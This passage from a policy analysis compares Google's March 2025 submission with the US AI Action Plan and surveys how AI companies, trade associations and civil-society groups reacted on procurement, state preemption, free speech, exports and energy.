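Google wanted federal agencies to buy AI from several vendors, move data easily between cloud services and approve new products faster. It also suggested action against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" and criticized unnamed "legacy" vendors. Microsoft was presumably the main target. These changes would have helped Google win business from companies whose products agencies already used.

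The administration had begun revising its purchasing rules before the plan appeared. Loeb & Loeb (2025) pointed to two budget office memos from earlier that year on how agencies use and buy AI. The plan's proposed system for choosing among several models fits Google's request well. But the plan does not mention moving data between cloud services or restrictive licensing, which mattered more to Google's competition with established suppliers.

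The plan's neutrality rule contradicts Google's broader principle that agencies should not create special compliance or purchasing requirements "just because a system includes AI components". Under the rule, agencies would contract with developers of frontier language models only if the developers ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". A company selling an ordinary database would not have to meet a similar requirement.

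Google had accepted guidelines on AI-specific risks if they related to the agency's purpose in buying the system. A defender of the neutrality rule could argue that biased answers are such a risk. That argument is reasonable when an agency uses a model to inform the public, but less convincing when it wants a model to write software, a use the rule does not exempt. Google wrote its request four months before the rule appeared, so it was objecting to extra paperwork in general, not taking a view on political bias.

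The plan's wording could also be read broadly, because it refers to developers and "their systems", which might include products that the government never buys. Skadden (2025) described the requirement as applying to models the government buys, and the executive order took this narrower form. The difference matters for Google because the general public also uses its Gemini models.

Even the order's easier way to comply, disclosing material such as a model's standing instructions, is in tension with Google's March submission. Google had urged the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that revealed trade secrets or helped people get around a model's safeguards, and disclosing detailed instructions could do either. It preferred model cards, which are documents describing a model for its users. The order's protection for internal parameters removes the most serious danger but would not keep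 the instructions private.

### Whether Google influenced the plan

The overlap between the two documents does not show that Google persuaded the plan's drafters, because other commenters asked for some of the same things. Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'* described the plan as following months of consultation with companies such as Google and OpenAI. Many others also had a chance to make their case. OpenAI filed a similar document on the same day as Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025), and TechTarget reported that both companies wanted relief from state laws.

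The administration may also have influenced Google's requests. It had made its dislike of regulation clear by March, and Google wrote its submission accordingly. Google had good reason to emphasize requests that officials were already inclined to grant. Its submission quoted Vice President JD Vance's February speech in Paris, which the plan's introduction also quotes.

The requests that went unanswered are better evidence of Google's influence than those that were met. If Google had unusual control over the drafting, the plan would probably have offered some help with patent review or restrictive software licensing, where the company's requests were closer to its particular business interests, but it offered none. Google could still have influenced the plan on energy or research, which it may have pressed harder in private. Settling the question would require earlier drafts of the plan or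 records of the company's meetings with OSTP.

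## How other companies and civil society responded

Most of the large AI companies praised the AI Action Plan within about a day of its release, weeks before Google did. They mainly liked its promises of faster construction and lighter regulation. Anthropic was the only leading developer to publish detailed criticism alongside its praise. Civil-society groups were mostly hostile, though several liked the plan's support for model testing and open-weight models.

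### The launch event

Trump presented the plan on July 23 at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race". The All-In Podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum hosted it, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026). Porat had spoken at the forum's own event in April. Tech Brew's *4 takeaways from Trump’s sweeping new ‘AI Action Plan’* noted that Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD, reportedly spoke in support of the plan.

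In his speech, Trump said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing "$320 billion or more" in data centers and AI infrastructure that year, Telecompetitor reported. That must be a combined figure, since it is far above Alphabet's own budget.

### What other AI developers said

Microsoft and OpenAI, also missing from the White House list, praised the plan. Microsoft's top lobbyist, Fred Humphries, said on the day of the release that the plan would speed up infrastructure and help students and workers gain skills, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft had asked for both in March, along with faster permitting and a stronger grid, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). The company declined to comment on the proposed review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations,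 one of which concerned Microsoft.

OpenAI did not answer a reporter's request for comment, but its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote on LinkedIn that the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to an article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful L.L.M*. In a fuller response, an October 27 letter to OSTP, Lehane (2025) wrote that the company was "pleased" with the plan's recognition of AI's importance and supported its workforce policies. He then asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what he said the country had added in 2024. Google also followed its praise with a complaint about electricity.

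Meta praised the plan more warmly. In a statement that the White House quoted, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, credited Trump's "strong leadership on AI" and called the plan a bold step toward the right regulatory environment. The plan supports models that anyone can download, which Meta had devoted most of its March submission to defending, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta had also wanted an executive order declaring that training on copyrighted data is fair use, but it did not get one, and Kaplan's statement does not mention copyright.

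xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, welcomed "a positive step toward removing regulatory barriers" in a statement of two sentences. Amazon's reaction looks cooler in the White House list than it was, because the quoted passage is about "consistent standards" and contains no praise of the plan. In its full statement, Amazon welcomed the plan and said the country must prioritize energy and infrastructure for data centers. It had asked in March for easier approval of nuclear projects and transmission upgrades, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Amazon said it was working on consistent standards at both state and federal level, a milder position than Google's request for preemption.

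Anthropic's same-day response, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, was the most detailed. The company praised faster permitting, federal use of AI, research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's role in testing frontier models for national security risks. In its March submission, Anthropic (2025) had asked the government to preserve that center's predecessor, build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and find every task where AI could help federal workers.

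Its criticism had three parts:

- It objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. The H20 is weaker than the best American chips for training models but well suited to running them, because it moves data to and from memory quickly. Anthropic argued that no Chinese-made chip could match it in this respect.
- It wanted leading developers to have to report publicly on how they test their models and manage catastrophic risks, and said the plan should have done more on this.
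- It preferred a single national standard but opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act.

The White House quoted Anthropic at length but replaced nearly all of this with an ellipsis. It kept a closing phrase about "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls. A reader of the official list would see that Anthropic had concerns, but not that it was criticizing a decision the administration had just made.

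The developers differed most over exports, and their March submissions help explain why. Google had objected to the AI diffusion rule. OpenAI proposed in its submission (Lehane, 2025) to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top tier and remove limits on how much computing power they could buy. Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule by letting middle-tier countries order fewer chips without a license. Trump's decision to rescind the rule therefore suited Google best. Controls had reached Anthropic's own products by July 2026, when Brookings reported that the administration had told the company to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models.

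Google was unusually slow to comment. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all commented quickly, even though the FTC was investigating Microsoft and suing the other two, so legal caution alone does not explain Google's delay well.

### Trade groups

Many trade associations endorsed the plan, including several that Google belongs to. Google publishes an annual list of the politically active groups that receive the most money from its US policy team. The table compares the 2025 list with statements collected by the White House and by Iyer (2025) in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. Google's list includes trade associations, charities and research institutes, so being listed does not always mean that Google is a formal member, but for a trade association it is good evidence of membership.

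| Trade group | What it emphasized | On Google's list? |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Less red tape, more investment | Yes |
| TechNet | Workforce, infrastructure, fewer regulatory barriers | Yes |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Infrastructure, exports, open models | Yes |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Energy, exports, government use of AI | Yes |
| Software & Information Industry Association | Workforce and AI literacy | Yes |
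| Consumer Technology Association | Less red tape, wider AI adoption | Yes |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Conflicting state laws, permitting | Yes |
| Business Roundtable | Permitting and workforce | Yes |
| Data Center Coalition | Growth of the data center industry | Yes |
| Business Software Alliance | Training, infrastructure, purchasing | No |

Tech Brew separately names Google as a member of NetChoice, along with Amazon and Meta.

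The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, to which Google also belongs, praised much of the plan but objected to the "woke" AI order. Its representative Peter Leroe-Muñoz told Axios that "politics are infecting the discussion around the technical aspects" and that the order's ambiguous language would make compliance harder. One would expect Google to hold a similar view, because it had opposed special purchasing rules for AI in March. But the group represents hundreds of companies, from startups to Huawei, and Leroe-Muñoz did not say he was speaking for Google in particular.

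Statements like these are weak evidence of any one member's opinion. An association usually says what most members can accept, and a company that disagrees with one sentence has little reason to protest. Google says on its *Transparency* page that working with or sponsoring a group does not mean endorsing its entire agenda or its advocacy positions. The groups it lists include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Public Knowledge, all of which attacked the plan, as well as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction".

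AI Progress (2025), whose members include Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, filed comments with OSTP about the importance of existing copyright law to AI. Google had said much the same in its own submission. In March, TechNet also made a request similar to Google's, asking for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place.

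### State authority

Iyer collected the civil-society statements within a day of the release, so they are first reactions. One group, Demand Progress, said it was still reviewing the plan.

Many civil society groups objected to the plan's pressure on states. Cody Venzke of the ACLU argued that Trump was acting without statutory authority and against the Senate's recent vote. He said the plan would stifle local efforts to protect people from biased AI in employment, education, health care and policing. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained that states could not tell which laws would count as "burdensome" or which federal funds they might lose.

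The plan's supporters reply that conflicting state laws would protect large companies more than consumers. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm a16z told Axios that a 50-state patchwork would make it harder for startups to compete with incumbents that have "deeper pockets". The US Chamber of Commerce, in an August article by Richards (2025), said the plan reflected many of the principles in its own March submission. Supporters can also point out that the plan does not itself override any state law and leaves room for "prudent" ones. That eases the fear of immediate preemption but doesn't resolve Gedye's point, because a vague threat to funding may be enough to make a legislature drop a bill.

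The objection partly applies to Google too. Google wanted preemption to come from Congress, so Venzke's argument about presidential power does not apply. His examples mostly concern how employers and public services use AI, not the development of frontier models. But as Platformer noted, Google's submission also said developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Groups that want states to regulate AI where Congress has not are unlikely to accept that.

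### Free speech

Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the neutrality rule could violate the First Amendment. She accepted that the government may choose which AI services to buy, but worried that it might refuse to deal with a developer because of the output its products give other users. Samir Jain of CDT said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". He also opposed the plan's proposal to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines that many companies use.

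Supporters presented the rule as protecting free speech. Wesley Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the plan's emphasis on AI "free of ideological bias". The executive order's narrower scope is a better answer to Walsh. It removes much of her concern if officials keep to it, but does not settle who decides what counts as bias. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, cited a case in which xAI's chatbot Grok said the company had tried to train it "to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but Markey's broader point was that Republicans would have opened an investigation if Gemini had said the reverse.

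On this subject, the critics were closer to Google's March position than the administration was. They defended a developer's freedom to decide how its models answer, a freedom Google has an interest in keeping.

### Market power and the People's AI Action Plan

Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, called the plan a "handout to already-entrenched, powerful tech companies". He argued that the real limits on AI innovation are access to data, computing power and research talent, and that the plan does too little about all three. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it "yet another gift to Big Tech".

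More than 90 groups, including labor unions, backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" to protest what they saw as the industry's influence over AI policy at the expense of workers and families. The IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that dozens of groups had signed it before the White House released its own plan. The rival plan was therefore a response to the administration's general direction more than to particular provisions. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said "Big Tech interests" had written the official plan.

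That claim goes too far, since the plan did not give the largest developers the help they wanted on copyright. Teresa Carlson of the General Catalyst Institute, which had submitted comments on behalf of startups, described the drafting as "an inclusive process". Supporters can also cite the plan's shared computing for researchers and its backing for open-weight models, both of which help smaller competitors. Still, these benefits are modest compared with those of faster data center construction, which go mainly to companies that can afford to build.

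Garcia's objection applies to Google as one of the companies most likely to benefit, although Google's own requests had addressed all three of the limits he named. Google had mixed interests in the FTC review. John Lopatka, an antitrust professor at Penn State, told Bloomberg that the recommendation was "bound to benefit Microsoft" and other platforms. Under Biden, the FTC had also sent Alphabet questions about its investments in AI startups, so Google might welcome some restraint from the commission. But the Microsoft investigation covered software licensing, and Google had asked for government action on that subject in March.

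### Environmental harm

KD Chavez of the Climate Justice Alliance said the plan "opens the floodgates" to cooperation between technology and oil companies and weakens communities' ability to protect themselves. The racial justice group Color of Change objected to companies building polluting infrastructure in Black neighborhoods without residents' consent. The energy industry's reactions lend some support to Chavez's view. Chevron praised the plan's streamlined permitting, and the National Mining Association took the plan as an acknowledgment that coal plants are "essential to U.S. AI leadership".

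Anthropic made perhaps the best argument for building quickly: without enough domestic power, American developers might have to move operations overseas and expose sensitive technology to adversaries. The data center company QTS said construction would bring jobs and work for local suppliers. These benefits are real, but residents could get them without knowing how much pollution to expect or having a say in where companies build.

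Critics' call for more environmental oversight of technology companies is the objection that bears most directly on Google, which wanted to build quickly. Google's proposed carbon capture for gas plants might reduce the harm to the climate, but it would not satisfy these critics.

### What critics liked

Some critics supported much of the plan. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates AI safeguards, said the plan would increase oversight of AI systems while avoiding firm regulation. He welcomed its work on biosecurity, on evaluating models and on understanding how they reach their answers, but worried about its treatment of state laws. Jain called the plan "highly unbalanced" but praised its support for open models, model evaluations and AI security. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was sponsoring an AI safety bill, liked the safety research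 but accused the administration of "bullying" states.

Google had asked for much of what these critics praised, but it wanted testing to remain voluntary. Anthropic, by contrast, had told OSTP in March that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks.
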